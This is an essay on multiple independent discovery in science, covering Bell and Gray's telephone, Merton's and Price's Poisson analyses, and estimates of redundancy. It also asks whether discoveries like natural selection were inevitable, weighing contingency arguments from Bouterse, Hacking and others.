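# Does multiple independent discovery show that history would have turned out the same?

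## Multiple discoveries, and what they are said to show

A multiple discovery, or *multiple*, is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both proposed natural selection, and Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen. Scholars have been collecting such cases since at least the early nineteenth century. Many have concluded from them that the discoveries would have been made regardless of which individuals had lived, and some even claim that history would turn out much the same if it were run again.

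The telephone is a favourite example. By 1874 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray were competing in the United States to build a "harmonic telegraph", a device for sending several messages down one wire at once. Bell taught elocution in Boston and tutored deaf children, while Gray's company, Western Electric, supplied the telegraph company Western Union. Both men realised that a wire that could carry tones might also carry speech. On 11 February 1876 Gray drew a telephone in his notebook. On 14 February his lawyer filed a caveat at the US Patent Office, a formal notice that Gray intended to apply for a patent. The same day Bell's lawyer delivered a full application for a harmonic telegraph, covering its use for transmitting vocal sounds. The office suspended Bell's application so that Gray could submit a complete one, then lifted the suspension because Bell's papers appeared to have arrived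 two hours earlier. Bell received his patent on 7 March and got a telephone to work on 10 March.

Bell and Gray may not have worked as independently as the usual account suggests. In 1886 Zenas Wilber, the patent examiner, swore that he had shown Bell the drawing in Gray's caveat and that Bell had given him a hundred dollars. Bell denied it under oath. Wilber had sworn the opposite the year before, and lawyers for a company that Bell's firm was suing had drafted the new affidavit. Bell's drawings also show liquid transmitters, the component in dispute, as early as 1873. On the whole, the evidence favours two separate inventions, though the men knew of each other and worked in the same small trade.

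People usually take a simple lesson from the story, that the invention would have happened anyway. The broadcaster Indiana Public Media (2021), for example, asks whether we would still have the telephone if Bell had never lived, and offers Gray as the reason to think so.

### From Kroeber to Kelly

The inference owes much of its influence to the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber. In *The Superorganic*, Kroeber (1917) attacked the idea, then popular among eugenicists, that heredity drives civilisation. He granted that inventors are unusually able, but held that such people appear at a regular rate everywhere and that what they invent depends on the civilisation around them. As evidence he listed multiples such as Bell and Gray's invention of the telephone, the two predictions of Neptune, the rival steamboats, and the two parties that reached the South Pole in one summer.

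Kroeber was sure that if Wallace had died at sea among the Malay islands, and Darwin had kept his theory private a few years longer and then died of an illness, others would have done their work "immediately, as history reckons time". He made a bolder claim about genetics. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1865, and biologists ignored them until 1900, when De Vries, Correns and Tschermak rediscovered them within weeks of one another. Without those three, Kroeber wrote, six other people would have announced the same thing within another year.

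Kroeber had no evidence for the six followers. He inferred them from the two or three he could see. His thought experiments about deaths all remove a person and leave the biology of the day unchanged. When he imagined a change in the surroundings instead, he got the opposite answer. Kroeber thought that if Darwin had been born fifty years earlier, the idea would not have come to him, or he would have dropped it, or the world would have ignored it. So on Kroeber's account, the discovery of natural selection depended heavily on the state of European civilisation in the 1850s. He wrote of a majestic order in history, but he gave no argument that civilisation had to reach that state, or reach it then.

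Five years later, two sociologists compiled a much longer list than his paragraph of examples. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries with more than one independent author, gathered mostly from histories of science. The list includes sunspots, which four men found in 1611, the steamboat, to which five had a claim, and the telephone. Deciding what to include took judgement. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's contribution of 1571 and Harvey's of 1616 seemed too different, but they kept the nebular hypothesis, although Kant published his version 41 years before Laplace and in less scientific detail.

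"Are Inventions Inevitable?" argues that once the preconditions for an invention are in place, it will come, and it will not depend on any single inventor. Given boats and steam engines, for example, somebody was very likely to put an engine in a boat. Nobody can say with confidence what the preconditions for the wheel were. The wheel is a *singleton*, a discovery that, so far as anyone knows, happened only once. Singletons do not refute the thesis, because once an invention has spread widely, nobody has any reason to make it again.

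Robert Merton, the sociologist who did most to develop the subject, turned that last thought into a general claim. In 1961 he reported on 264 multiples he had studied with Elinor Barber, and proposed that multiples are the normal pattern in science and singletons the exception that needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes the claim in its strongest form: "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that look like singletons. On this view, a singleton is a discovery that others would have made if someone had not got there first. Merton observed that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which suggests that they expect a rival to be close. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, counted this among the more plausible of Merton's supporting observations. Merton also pointed to Henry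 Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that others later made again.

A thesis under which every singleton counts as an unfinished multiple is hard to refute, and it still attracts support. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) supports its core with evidence from more than 40 million journal articles, but disputes the statistical model that Merton's counts suggested.

Merton was more careful than many who borrowed from him. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, began by noting that the idea was itself a multiple, reached by Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among many others. He then put "inevitability" in quotation marks and said that it holds only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so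 they cannot tell how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton therefore warned that if funders tried to avoid waste by giving only one or two grants for each problem, a discovery that had looked certain might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the boldest claim. He argued in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technologies arrive in a largely fixed order, so a rerun of history would bring much the same inventions in much the same order. A *replay* is a rerun, real or simulated, that starts a process again from an earlier state to see whether the outcome recurs. The image comes from a debate in biology. Stephen Jay Gould thought that if one could rerun "the tape of life", even a minute change would lead evolution somewhere very different, while Simon Conway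 Morris thought that evolution keeps arriving at the same solutions. *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Measure for Measure, discusses scientific multiples alongside that debate, and by 2025 people were using the same reasoning to argue that the course of AI is already fixed. Kroeber had asked what would follow if Darwin died, but a claim about replays has to hold under a much wider range of changes.

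### What makes an outcome contingent

An outcome that might not have recurred is usually called "contingent". Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, found eight distinct uses of the word among historians and social scientists, including chance, free will, unpredictability and dependence on something else. Several of these contradict one another, and writers often switch between them within a single work.

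The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997) proposed in *Historical contingency* that an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its resting place is close to necessary. The direction in which a pencil balanced on its tip will fall is highly contingent because it depends on the faintest draught, although the same laws of mechanics govern both objects.

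Here, a *perturbation* is any change to a past condition, such as a death, a war or a missing instrument. An outcome is *insensitive*, or robust, if it would still have occurred under most perturbations of a stated size and date. It is *contingent* to the extent that modest perturbations would have prevented or changed it. Both are matters of degree and depend on how one describes the outcome, a point that Ben-Menahem returned to in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009).

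Historians already make judgements of this kind, mostly without using this vocabulary. Edward Gibbon thought that gout had kept the Ottoman sultan Bayezid I from conquering much of central Europe, which implies that the political map of Europe was sensitive to one man's illness. Maar (2014), in *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, defends these thought experiments because they make explicit how sensitive a historian takes an event to be. He also notes that historians who rank the alternatives often give no criteria for the ranking. A historian's confident claim that something would have happened anyway may therefore be only an opinion.

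### Why determinism does not settle it

Even if the laws of nature are deterministic, so that everything that happened had to happen, the telephone included, history might have turned out differently from a different starting point. Bouterse (2016) explains why in *Nature and history*. He defines determinism as meaning that any state of the world is compatible with only one state at a later time. We can picture possible histories as lines running from left to right through time, with the vertical distance between two lines showing how much the histories differ at that moment. In a deterministic world no line ever forks, but lines that start close together may drift far apart, and lines that start far apart may run together. If they drift apart, a slight difference at the start would have produced a very different present. If they run together, even a considerable difference would have disappeared.

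Indeterminism also leaves the question open. If it is true, the same starting point can lead to different histories, but those histories may later converge or keep diverging. So someone who believes in real chance can still think the telephone was bound to be invented, and someone who believes every event has a sufficient cause can think it was a fluke. They disagree about whether different histories would converge on the same invention.

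Bouterse's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. The fact that somebody tried to kill him fits many slightly different states of the world, and he dies in some and survives in others. A determinist can hold that the world war happened only in the states where he dies, or that it happened in both. The first view makes the war contingent, while the second implies only that his survival would not have prevented it.

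Bouterse applies the same reasoning to a seventeenth-century scientific dispute. The chemist Robert Boyle championed experiment, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes opposed him, and Boyle won. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer explained the victory by the politics of Restoration England and Boyle's allies there. On Bouterse's reading, Boyle's victory was fixed once all those forces were in play, but the political order itself could have been different, so the victory was not inevitable. Multiples raise the same difficulty, because a discovery can follow reliably from its circumstances even if those circumstances did not have to arise.

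### How large a change, and how early

The claim that the telephone was inevitable is therefore incomplete unless one says which changes to history would not have prevented it. Bell's death in January 1876 would have been a small, late change, and the telephone might well have been invented anyway. If nobody had built a working electric telegraph, the change would have been much larger, and the telephone might well have been delayed by decades or never invented.

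The date of a change matters separately from its size. Bouterse observes that if scientific development depends on its path, the science of 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because many of the alternatives open in 1915 were no longer available. An early change has the longest time to grow if histories diverge, but also the longest time to fade if they converge. We therefore can't apply a conclusion about 1876 to 1776 without some view about whether histories diverge or converge.

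Kroeber thought genetics was "infallibly" due in 1900, the year three men found Mendel's laws. Gregory Radick (2005), in *Other Histories, Other Biologies*, uses the case of genetics to ask whether quite different histories would have produced roughly the same biology. The three men's discoveries do not settle this, because all three lived in the same history.

### Two claims in one

The case of Bell and Gray can support two claims, and the usual inference conflates them. The more modest claim concerns *redundancy*, the chance that someone else would soon have made the discovery if all other conditions had stayed the same. The parallel filings are real evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell alone, since without him there would still have been Gray. But testimony before the Supreme Court, which upheld Bell's patent in 1888, indicated that the device in Gray's caveat would not have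 worked, so someone would still have had to finish the job. Redundancy also does not make the extra discoverers superfluous. Merton called that old conclusion a fallacy. A published finding can be ignored, as Mendel's was, and several independent announcements make it more likely to get attention.

The larger claim, insensitivity, is that the telephone would have been invented even if the surroundings had been different. Telegraphy might have remained a laboratory curiosity, for example, or no company might have wanted to send more messages down each wire, or American law might have given inventors no way to profit from their work. Gray's caveat doesn't support this claim, because each of these changes would have affected Gray as well as Bell.

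There are three gaps between the claim that discoveries are often made independently and the claim that history would have turned out the same. First, co-discoverers share their *prerequisites*, meaning the knowledge, instruments, institutions and demand that a discovery needs, so a change that removes one of these can stop all the co-discoverers at once. Second, every listed multiple discovery comes from the single history that took place, so even hundreds of cases cannot show directly how often other histories would have reached the same point. Third, the lists describe outcomes at a coarse *grain*. A change might still have left the world with a telephone while preventing Bell's telephone of 1876 and everything that depended on its being his.

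## What a count of multiple discoveries measures

Merton's list of multiples and Ogburn and Thomas's both lack a denominator. A search for multiples passes over the discoveries that only one person made, and nobody can list the discoveries that no one made. The lists prove that several people can reach the same idea, but estimating how often they do requires either a model of the missing cases or a field whose members record nearly everything they find.

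### Price's apples

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded men who all reach up at once to pick one. Some apples get one hand, some get two or three, and some hang untouched. The apples are findable things, meaning whatever scientists could discover in a given period, and the men are the scientists. If each man reaches at random and ignores the others, the number of hands on an apple follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event occurs when it has many independent chances to occur. The chance that exactly n people find a given thing is

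P(n) = e^(−μ) μ^n / n!

Here μ (mu) is the average number of discoverers per findable thing, including things nobody finds, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. With a thousand men and a thousand apples, μ is 1. The table compares the model's figures with the cases in Merton's list.

| Independent discoverers | Poisson model (1,000 findable things, μ = 1) | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
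| 0 | 368 | cannot appear |
| 1 | 368 | left out |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The columns agree well for up to four discoverers. Part of this agreement comes from choosing the number of apples, which the model leaves open. When μ is 1, a thousand apples yield 264 multiples, exactly Merton's total. Ratios give a stricter test because the number of apples cancels out. In the model, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, and Merton's 51 triplets and 179 doublets make μ about 0.85. The ratio of quadruplets to triplets is μ/4, and his 17 quadruplets and 51 triplets make μ about 1.33. With only 17 quadruplets, chance could explain that difference. But it can hardly explain the bottom row, five or more discoverers, where Merton had 17 cases and the model gives four, so no single μ fits the whole list.

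The top row is hard to reconcile with the idea that discoveries are inevitable. When μ is 1, e^(−μ) is 0.37, so 37% of the discoveries that scientists could have made in the period go unmade. Singletons also outnumber multiples by 368 to 264, although Merton thought singletons were the exception. In the model, e^(−μ) also determines redundancy. The men choose independently, so if Bell is one of them, the chance that nobody else picks his apple is also 37%.

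These figures depend on the assumption that every findable thing has the same μ. Suppose Price's tree had ten thousand more apples on branches that hardly anyone reaches for, each with a μ of 0.01. On average they would add about 9,900 unfound things, 99 singletons and half a doublet. A historian compiling multiples would end up with practically the same list as before, yet the share of findable things that go unfound would have risen from 37% to 93%. A list of multiples, however long, therefore can't show how many findable things nobody found.

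### Where the model fails

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton did the most to develop the Poisson model. He searched by hand for a decade and compiled 1,434 multiples from 1350 to 1990. He took the Poisson pattern as evidence that multiples happen largely by chance, because many people each have a small probability of success. On his reading, they depend less on the ripeness of the times than Kroeber and Merton supposed.

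In *Historical Distributions of Multiple Discoveries and Theories of Scientific Change* (1983), the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner criticized the assumption that discoverers are independent. Scientists read one another's work, and most of them drop a problem once someone has solved it. Brannigan and Wanner preferred a model in which each time something is discovered, it becomes less likely to be discovered again. Simonton responded in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (1986) by analyzing their model.

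Brannigan and Wanner were surely right that news travels, and some institutions exist to make it travel faster. Merton describes an American clearing house, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange. One of its explicit functions was to spare scientists the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that somebody else had already done the work. Scientists who hear in time give up work that would have made them co-discoverers, so a count of multiples understates redundancy where news travels fast. But this mechanism reduces the number of discoveries with many discoverers, and Merton's list has too many of those.

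The surplus makes sense if potential discoveries differ widely in how many people look for them and how hard they are to find. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, gives an example from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. In 1977 Fiorini and Wilson conjectured that every network of a certain kind contains a triangle, and Fisk made the same conjecture at the same time. Whitty thinks that anyone at the forefront of the subject might have done so. Tom Fowler proved the conjecture in 1998, as a doctoral student of a leading exponent of a difficult method that only a small group of mathematicians used. Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof was very unlikely.

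At the other extreme, Kolata (2006) reports in *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* on a paper in *Operations Research* about how an investor acting at random could outperform a group of professional stock pickers. Rakesh Vohra and his co-authors later learned that others had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s, and Vohra said nobody had ever realised the work was not original. If μ were 1 for every findable thing, the chance of 16 or more discoverers would be about two in a hundred trillion. The rediscoveries were spread over decades, so they are not a multiple in the strict sense, but no model with one average for everything can account for them.

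### Forty million papers

Li and colleagues compared the Poisson model with much more data. Their method starts from citations. For any given paper, they sort later papers into those that cite it but none of its references (N_i), those that cite both (N_j), and those that cite only its references (N_k). They then calculate the disruption index:

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

The index runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high when later researchers cite it but not the work it built on. Li and colleagues argue that the index mostly reflects whether a paper has displaced its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. Their evidence is that a high-scoring paper and its most-cited reference share a field label 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% if the labels were assigned at random.

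Li and colleagues treat several papers as a multiple when they displace the same reference. Church in 1936 and Turing in 1937, for example, both displaced a paper by Gödel. From more than 40 million journal articles, they selected 12,564 with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and used a language model to help identify 624 multiples among them. They compared these with Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434, and 880 from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of three-dimensional protein structures. In all four sets, most multiples had few discoverers and a handful had far more than the Poisson model predicts.

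The long tail is probably real, since it appears in sets compiled by different people in different ways and agrees with the bottom row of Merton's figures. The 624 new cases are the weakest part of the evidence, because two papers can displace the same reference without being independent. Li and colleagues' other main example is the double helix, which Watson and Crick proposed in 1953 alongside a paper by Franklin and Gosling. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model.

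*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index also goes wrong on the cases it is supposed to find. Suppose two papers announce the same breakthrough and the second cites the first in passing. Every later paper that cites both then counts as citing the second paper together with one of its references. That single citation between the two can lower the second paper's score from 1 to −1. Kim and colleagues built a different measure from the whole citation network and examined the ten papers on which it disagreed most with the index. All ten involved either a simultaneous breakthrough or a single breakthrough that its authors had published in two papers. So Li and colleagues have probably missed some real multiples as well as including some doubtful ones.

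They still take their results as support for Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable, but that doesn't follow. A long tail means attention is uneven, and for the same average number of discoverers, uneven attention leaves more things unfound. If every findable thing has a μ of 1, 37% go unfound. If half have a μ of 1.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is still 1, but 53% go unfound.

Their numbers also don't suggest that most breakthroughs are multiples. For half of the 12,564 papers to belong to multiples, the average multiple would need about ten members, but nearly nine in ten of Merton's had two or three. Li and colleagues started with successful papers, so their data, like Merton's, exclude breakthroughs that nobody made.

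### How often it happens

Instead of using a model, one can take a group of projects, papers or patents, count them all and check for duplicates. The economist Matt Clancy reviews five such attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*, and nearly all of them suggest a duplication rate of a few per cent or less.

The oldest is a survey from the spring of 1966, in which Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether anyone had ever anticipated their work. Of those who answered, 63% said it had happened at least once, and 16% more than once. These figures seem to support Merton strongly, but being anticipated was rare in any one project. Only 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of a current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, Clancy reasons, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%. A scientist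 who runs that risk each time has a 63% chance of being beaten at least once in about forty projects, so the two answers are compatible.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate without relying on anyone's memory. Biologists who work out the structure of a protein normally deposit it in the Protein Data Bank before they publish, and the archive usually keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had each finished closely related structures without knowing of the other's work. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins. This is the best figure available because the archive holds nearly every solved structure, including those of teams that came second. Li and colleagues took 880 of their multiples from the same archive, so a field can produce hundreds of multiples even when about 97% of its results have a single discoverer.

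The remaining three attempts use texts and patent files. Painter and colleagues searched articles on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical words new to the field. Of the 3,488 new words that reappeared in a later year, 197, or 5.6%, were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2–3% is a more plausible rate.

Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers in the medical database PubMed, or about one pair per 2,700 papers. The true rate is higher by an unknown factor, because his method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three articles with accessible full text cite them together.

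Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, American law gave the patent to whoever had invented first, and when two applicants claimed the same invention, the Patent Office opened an "interference" to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Inventors filed about 6.3 million applications that led to patents over the corresponding years, so even if every interference was a true multiple, only about 0.02% of inventions had a simultaneous rival. A collision like Bell and Gray's at the Patent Office is very rare by that standard, at least among modern patents. The figure surely leaves out rivals who never filed because they saw that they had lost.

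### Twenty years without the discoverer

These rates measure how often people reach the same result at about the same time. Redundancy is about whether someone else would have found the result if the discoverer had dropped out. Nobody can observe that directly, because once a result is public, the people best able to find it again have no reason to try. Clancy estimates it by assuming that the risk of being beaten would have stayed the same each year. If the chance that somebody else publishes a result in any one year is p, the chance that nobody has published it after T years is (1 − p)^T. At 2% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 0.98^20, or 67%. At 3%, it is 54%. So for a typical result, the odds are against anyone else finding it within twenty years.

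This is Price's calculation of the share of untouched apples, extended over time. A yearly chance of 2–3% over twenty years corresponds to a μ of 0.4 to 0.6, and e^(−μ) gives the same 54–67% of results still unfound. Clancy thinks the estimate may overstate redundancy, because it is based on projects that last one year. If projects last two years and the same 2–3% risk applies to each whole project, 74–82% of results are still unfound after twenty years.

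The calculation assumes that p stays the same for twenty years, but it may change. A missed discovery may become easier to make as neighbouring results accumulate, or the field may move on and never return to it. In an example Whitty gives, Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations in 1979. Camille Jordan had published most of it in an 1870 treatise, but mathematicians had overlooked it. The theorem became useful only as they worked towards a complete classification of the simple groups, the building blocks of the subject. Its yearly chance of rediscovery was apparently close to zero for a century and then high enough for two people to discover it at once.

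Patent files offer a rough check over a longer period. In a sample of 1.4 million American patents from 1999 to 2007, examiners later cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting someone else's application for lack of novelty. Many of those applications overlapped with the older patent only in part, and Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patents were truly reinvented within the decade, or about 0.8% a year. He does not put much weight on this number, because some applicants may have copied the earlier patent and tried to get a variation past the examiner, while other inventors found the earlier patent in a search and gave up. Wars and political divisions provide better evidence, because they have kept scientists from reading one another's work.

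### The trunk and the twigs

The discussion so far assumes an average discovery, but Merton's examples are far from average. Calculus and natural selection are on the lists because historians remember them. If important ideas attract more people, a list of famous discoveries will contain many more multiples than a random sample would, though it will still be accurate about famous discoveries.

Important ideas attract more people. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only what a scientist could have known before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Far more teams worked on the proteins with the highest predicted citations. In Hill and Stein's main data, the most popular cluster of related proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins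 with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. Hagstrom surveyed scientists and found that those whose work others cited more often were more likely to report that someone had anticipated them, even after he allowed for how much they had published.

Clancy therefore tries a 10% chance per year that someone discovers an important idea. The chance that nobody has found it after twenty years is then 0.9^20, or 12%, compared with more than half for the typical result. He concludes that the main trunk of scientific and technical knowledge is fairly robust, but the positions of its branches and twigs are not.

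The direction of the effect is well supported, but the 10% is an illustration that nobody has measured. The evidence on proteins also comes from a field where scientists can tell beforehand which targets matter, and where the next target is usually obvious. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are the ones whose importance appears only in retrospect, because few people try for them. Mendel's laws fit that description, since they went unnoticed until 1900 but turned out to be fundamental.

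In all these calculations, redundancy depends on how many people try. Merton, who had warned against funding too few teams, wanted to know how much duplicated effort brings the chance of success close to its maximum. If each team has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of ten teams solves it is 89%, and with twenty teams it is 99%. Losing one of twenty teams therefore makes almost no difference, whereas losing the only team removes the discovery. Merton described genius in similar terms, as the equivalent of a considerable array of lesser scientists who would eventually have made the same discoveries. On that view, losing a Newton would mostly delay discoveries, though a count of multiples doesn't measure how long the delay would be.

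The chance that someone else would have invented the telephone or discovered natural selection within twenty years was probably high, and close to nine in ten if Clancy's 10% is about right. For an ordinary scientific paper, the chance is between a third and a half, and for an ordinary patent it may be well under a fifth. These are all estimates of redundancy that assume the same journals, instruments and funders.

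## When the shared prerequisites could have been missing

Price's model needs one more number before it can cover histories with different journals, instruments or funders. Take all the histories that a stated range of perturbations would produce, and let q be the share of them in which a discovery's prerequisites are in place. In those histories the number of discoverers follows the Poisson distribution with mean μ, as before. In all the others, nobody makes the discovery. The chance that somebody makes it is therefore

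P(discovery) = q(1 − e^(−μ))

and the chance that exactly n people make it, for any n from 1 upwards, is

P(n) = q e^(−μ) μ^n / n!

A historian who studies a discovery already knows that somebody made it. To find how many discoverers to expect in such a case, divide the second expression by the first:

P(n, given a discovery) = e^(−μ) μ^n / [n! (1 − e^(−μ))]

The two q's cancel, so once we know a discovery happened, the number of people who made it depends only on μ. The table compares a discovery whose prerequisites were nearly certain to arise with one whose prerequisites were a fluke, with μ = 3 in both cases.

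| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes the discovery | 86% | 9.5% |
| If so, exactly one person does | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| If so, exactly two do | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| If so, exactly ten do | 0.09% | 0.09% |

Suppose someone had picked out the discovery in advance, so that its happening at all counts as evidence. Finding exactly one discoverer would then favour q = 0.9 over q = 0.1 by nine to one, because the chances of that result are 13.4% and 1.5%. Finding ten would favour it by the same ratio, so the nine discoverers after the first add no evidence about q. Historians usually have even less to go on, because they choose their cases from among the discoveries that people made.

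Ten co-discoverers show that μ was probably high, which makes the discovery more likely in the histories where its prerequisites exist. But its overall chance can't exceed q, however many people made the discovery. If q is 0.4, a discovery with a μ of 1 has a 25% chance of happening, and one with a μ of 10 has a 40% chance.

The classic statements about multiples fit this formula better than the slogans drawn from them. Francis Bacon wrote about the subject three centuries before Merton. In Merton's summary, quoted by Whitty, Bacon held that discoveries are "offshoots of their time" once "the needed antecedent conditions obtain". Merton himself wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable when prerequisite kinds of knowledge and tools accumulate" and enough investigators turn to the problem. This means that 1 − e^(−μ) is close to 1, but it doesn't settle the value of q.

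Sharing is also part of what scholars mean by a multiple. In the encyclopedia article *Multiple Discovery*, Ione (1999) explains that the concept is meant to convey that scientists work in a community whose exchanges foster their discoveries. The citation measure that Li and colleagues used requires a common ancestor paper.

The cancellation assumes that μ and q vary separately, which may be false. Discoveries with many co-discoverers may tend to rest on widely known facts, which may be less likely to have been missing. In that case a long list of co-discoverers would be weak evidence for a high q. But widespread knowledge can still have a fragile origin, since thousands of people may read a book that only one person wrote.

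### Darwin, Wallace and Malthus

In 1798 the political economist Thomas Malthus published an essay arguing that human population can quickly outgrow its food supply, so that competition constantly holds it in check. By 1838 Darwin knew that breeders create new races of animals and plants by choosing which ones to breed, but he could not see how selection would work in nature. He recalled in *Charles Darwin from his Autobiography* that he read Malthus "for amusement" that October and at once saw that if more animals are born than can survive, any with a small advantage will tend to outlive the rest. (The American Museum of Natural History's *A Theory by Which to Work* dates the reading to late September.)

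Wallace had read the same essay about twelve years before he recalled its account of the "positive checks" on population, which were disease, accidents, war and famine. Darwin Then and Now's *Parallel Natural Selection Theories* quotes Wallace's 1905 autobiography, where he wrote that without Malthus he "should probably not have hit upon the theory of natural selection". The debt to Malthus was public knowledge by 1908, when the Linnean Society's *The Darwin-Wallace Celebration*, published for the fiftieth anniversary of the joint announcement, reprinted the two men's papers followed by extracts from Malthus.

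Wallace would still have discovered natural selection if Darwin had died young, but by his own account he probably would not have if Malthus had. Darwin would also have had to find the step he took from Malthus somewhere else. Malthus's early death could therefore have prevented both discoveries, so we can learn nothing about how likely Malthus was to write his essay from the fact that there were two discoverers.

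It is less clear how much depended on the essay itself. Wallace was writing nearly half a century after the event, and he said "probably". The historian Robert M. Young, in a chapter hosted by the website Psychoanalysis and Psychotherapy, argued that Malthus's assumptions about nature already ran through early nineteenth-century biological writing and the debates of natural theology. *Revolutions in the head*, by Secord, describes this as Young's "common context" thesis, in which biological and social theory grew from the same ground. If Young was right, a naturalist might have picked up the struggle for existence without reading Malthus. The prerequisite would then be a set of ideas widespread in British thought, which no single death could have removed. That would raise q, but Darwin and Wallace would still have depended on the same thing. Wallace attributed their success, where so many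 able people had failed, to a curious series of correspondences in their minds and surroundings.

The differences between co-discoverers are more informative. Peter Bowler, a historian of evolutionary theory, observes in Prospect's *What if...Darwin had been lost overboard?* (2013) that Darwin modelled nature on breeders' artificial selection and that nobody else at the time, including Wallace, saw that possibility. If Wallace reached natural selection without the breeders, then they were not a prerequisite, and a history without them could still have produced the theory. So co-discoverers can provide evidence about q after all, through what they did not have in common, and two people from very different backgrounds may provide more of it than ten from the same laboratory.

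This argument works only if Darwin and Wallace made the same discovery. Bowler doubts that Wallace clearly understood selection as acting on individuals rather than groups, and Radick (2016), in *Experimenting with the scientific past*, accepts that one may legitimately see the two formulations as not equivalent. If they were different theories, the breeders may have been essential to Darwin's.

### Shared background and the content of science

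Philosophers of science have made a similar argument about what scientists come to believe. In *Multiple discoveries, inevitability, and scientific realism*, Tambolo and Cevolani (2021) think we should reject the intuition that when separate groups reach the same result, that result must in some sense have been inevitable.

The dispute uses "inevitable" in a special sense that goes back to the philosopher Ian Hacking. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* gives his definition. A contingentist holds that a field could have developed into a science as successful as the actual one but incompatible with it in some non-trivial way, and an inevitabilist denies this. Inevitabilists can accept a history in which nobody ever studied heredity, because they claim only that successful inquiries into the same subject would agree. The dispute is therefore about r, the chance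 that a successful inquiry starting from other theories and instruments would reach the same result, rather than about q.

The essay in Measure for Measure explains why multiples are such weak evidence about r. Scientists working on the same question at the same time have usually learned the same theories and methods. They are exploring the same branch of possible theories, so we should expect them to find the same things. Other branches might hold equally successful theories that nobody has tried, perhaps a physics without quarks or a biology without genes. Both camps expect plenty of multiples, so finding them favours neither.

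Hacking argued that in laboratory science, theories, instruments and ways of processing data adjust to one another over time until they fit. Scientists test a theory with apparatus built on its assumptions, and they judge the apparatus partly by whether its readings agree with the theory. Once theory, apparatus and data processing fit together, a different result is unlikely, so two teams with the same training and equipment will tend to agree. On this account, a science could have settled into a different stable arrangement if it had started differently.

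Tambolo and Cevolani also conclude that shared background knowledge makes it harder to cite multiples in support of scientific realism, the view that well-confirmed theories are approximately true. When discoverers rely on the same background knowledge, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The argument holds for histories very different from ours but is weaker for similar ones. Co-discoverers differ in temperament, nationality, politics and often training. If results depended on such differences, independent researchers would rarely agree. Darwin and Wallace lived in what Bowler calls different cultural worlds, yet their theories were similar enough for people to argue about whether they were the same. A multiple discovery is therefore evidence that the result did not depend on the ways its discoverers differed.

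Inevitabilists can still argue that scientists would have reached the same theories because those theories describe how nature works. Bowler thinks that without Darwin the Victorians would have built their evolutionism on Lamarck's theory of inherited acquired characteristics. But he believes biologists would eventually have found natural selection, "because it does reflect an aspect of how nature actually works" (quoted in Bouterse). The historian Elizabeth Gasking made a similar claim about Mendel in 1959. She thought modern genetics would be nearly the same if his paper had been lost for good, because its rediscovery only sped up the field's birth.

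Bouterse replies that nature alone is not enough. Evidence that convinces one generation can fail to convince another, so the inevitabilist must also assume that the people examining it are rational or scientific in the right way. The contingency then lies in whether such people and institutions arise. A stricter list of prerequisites makes our results more likely if the prerequisites are met (higher r), but makes the prerequisites less likely to be met (lower q).

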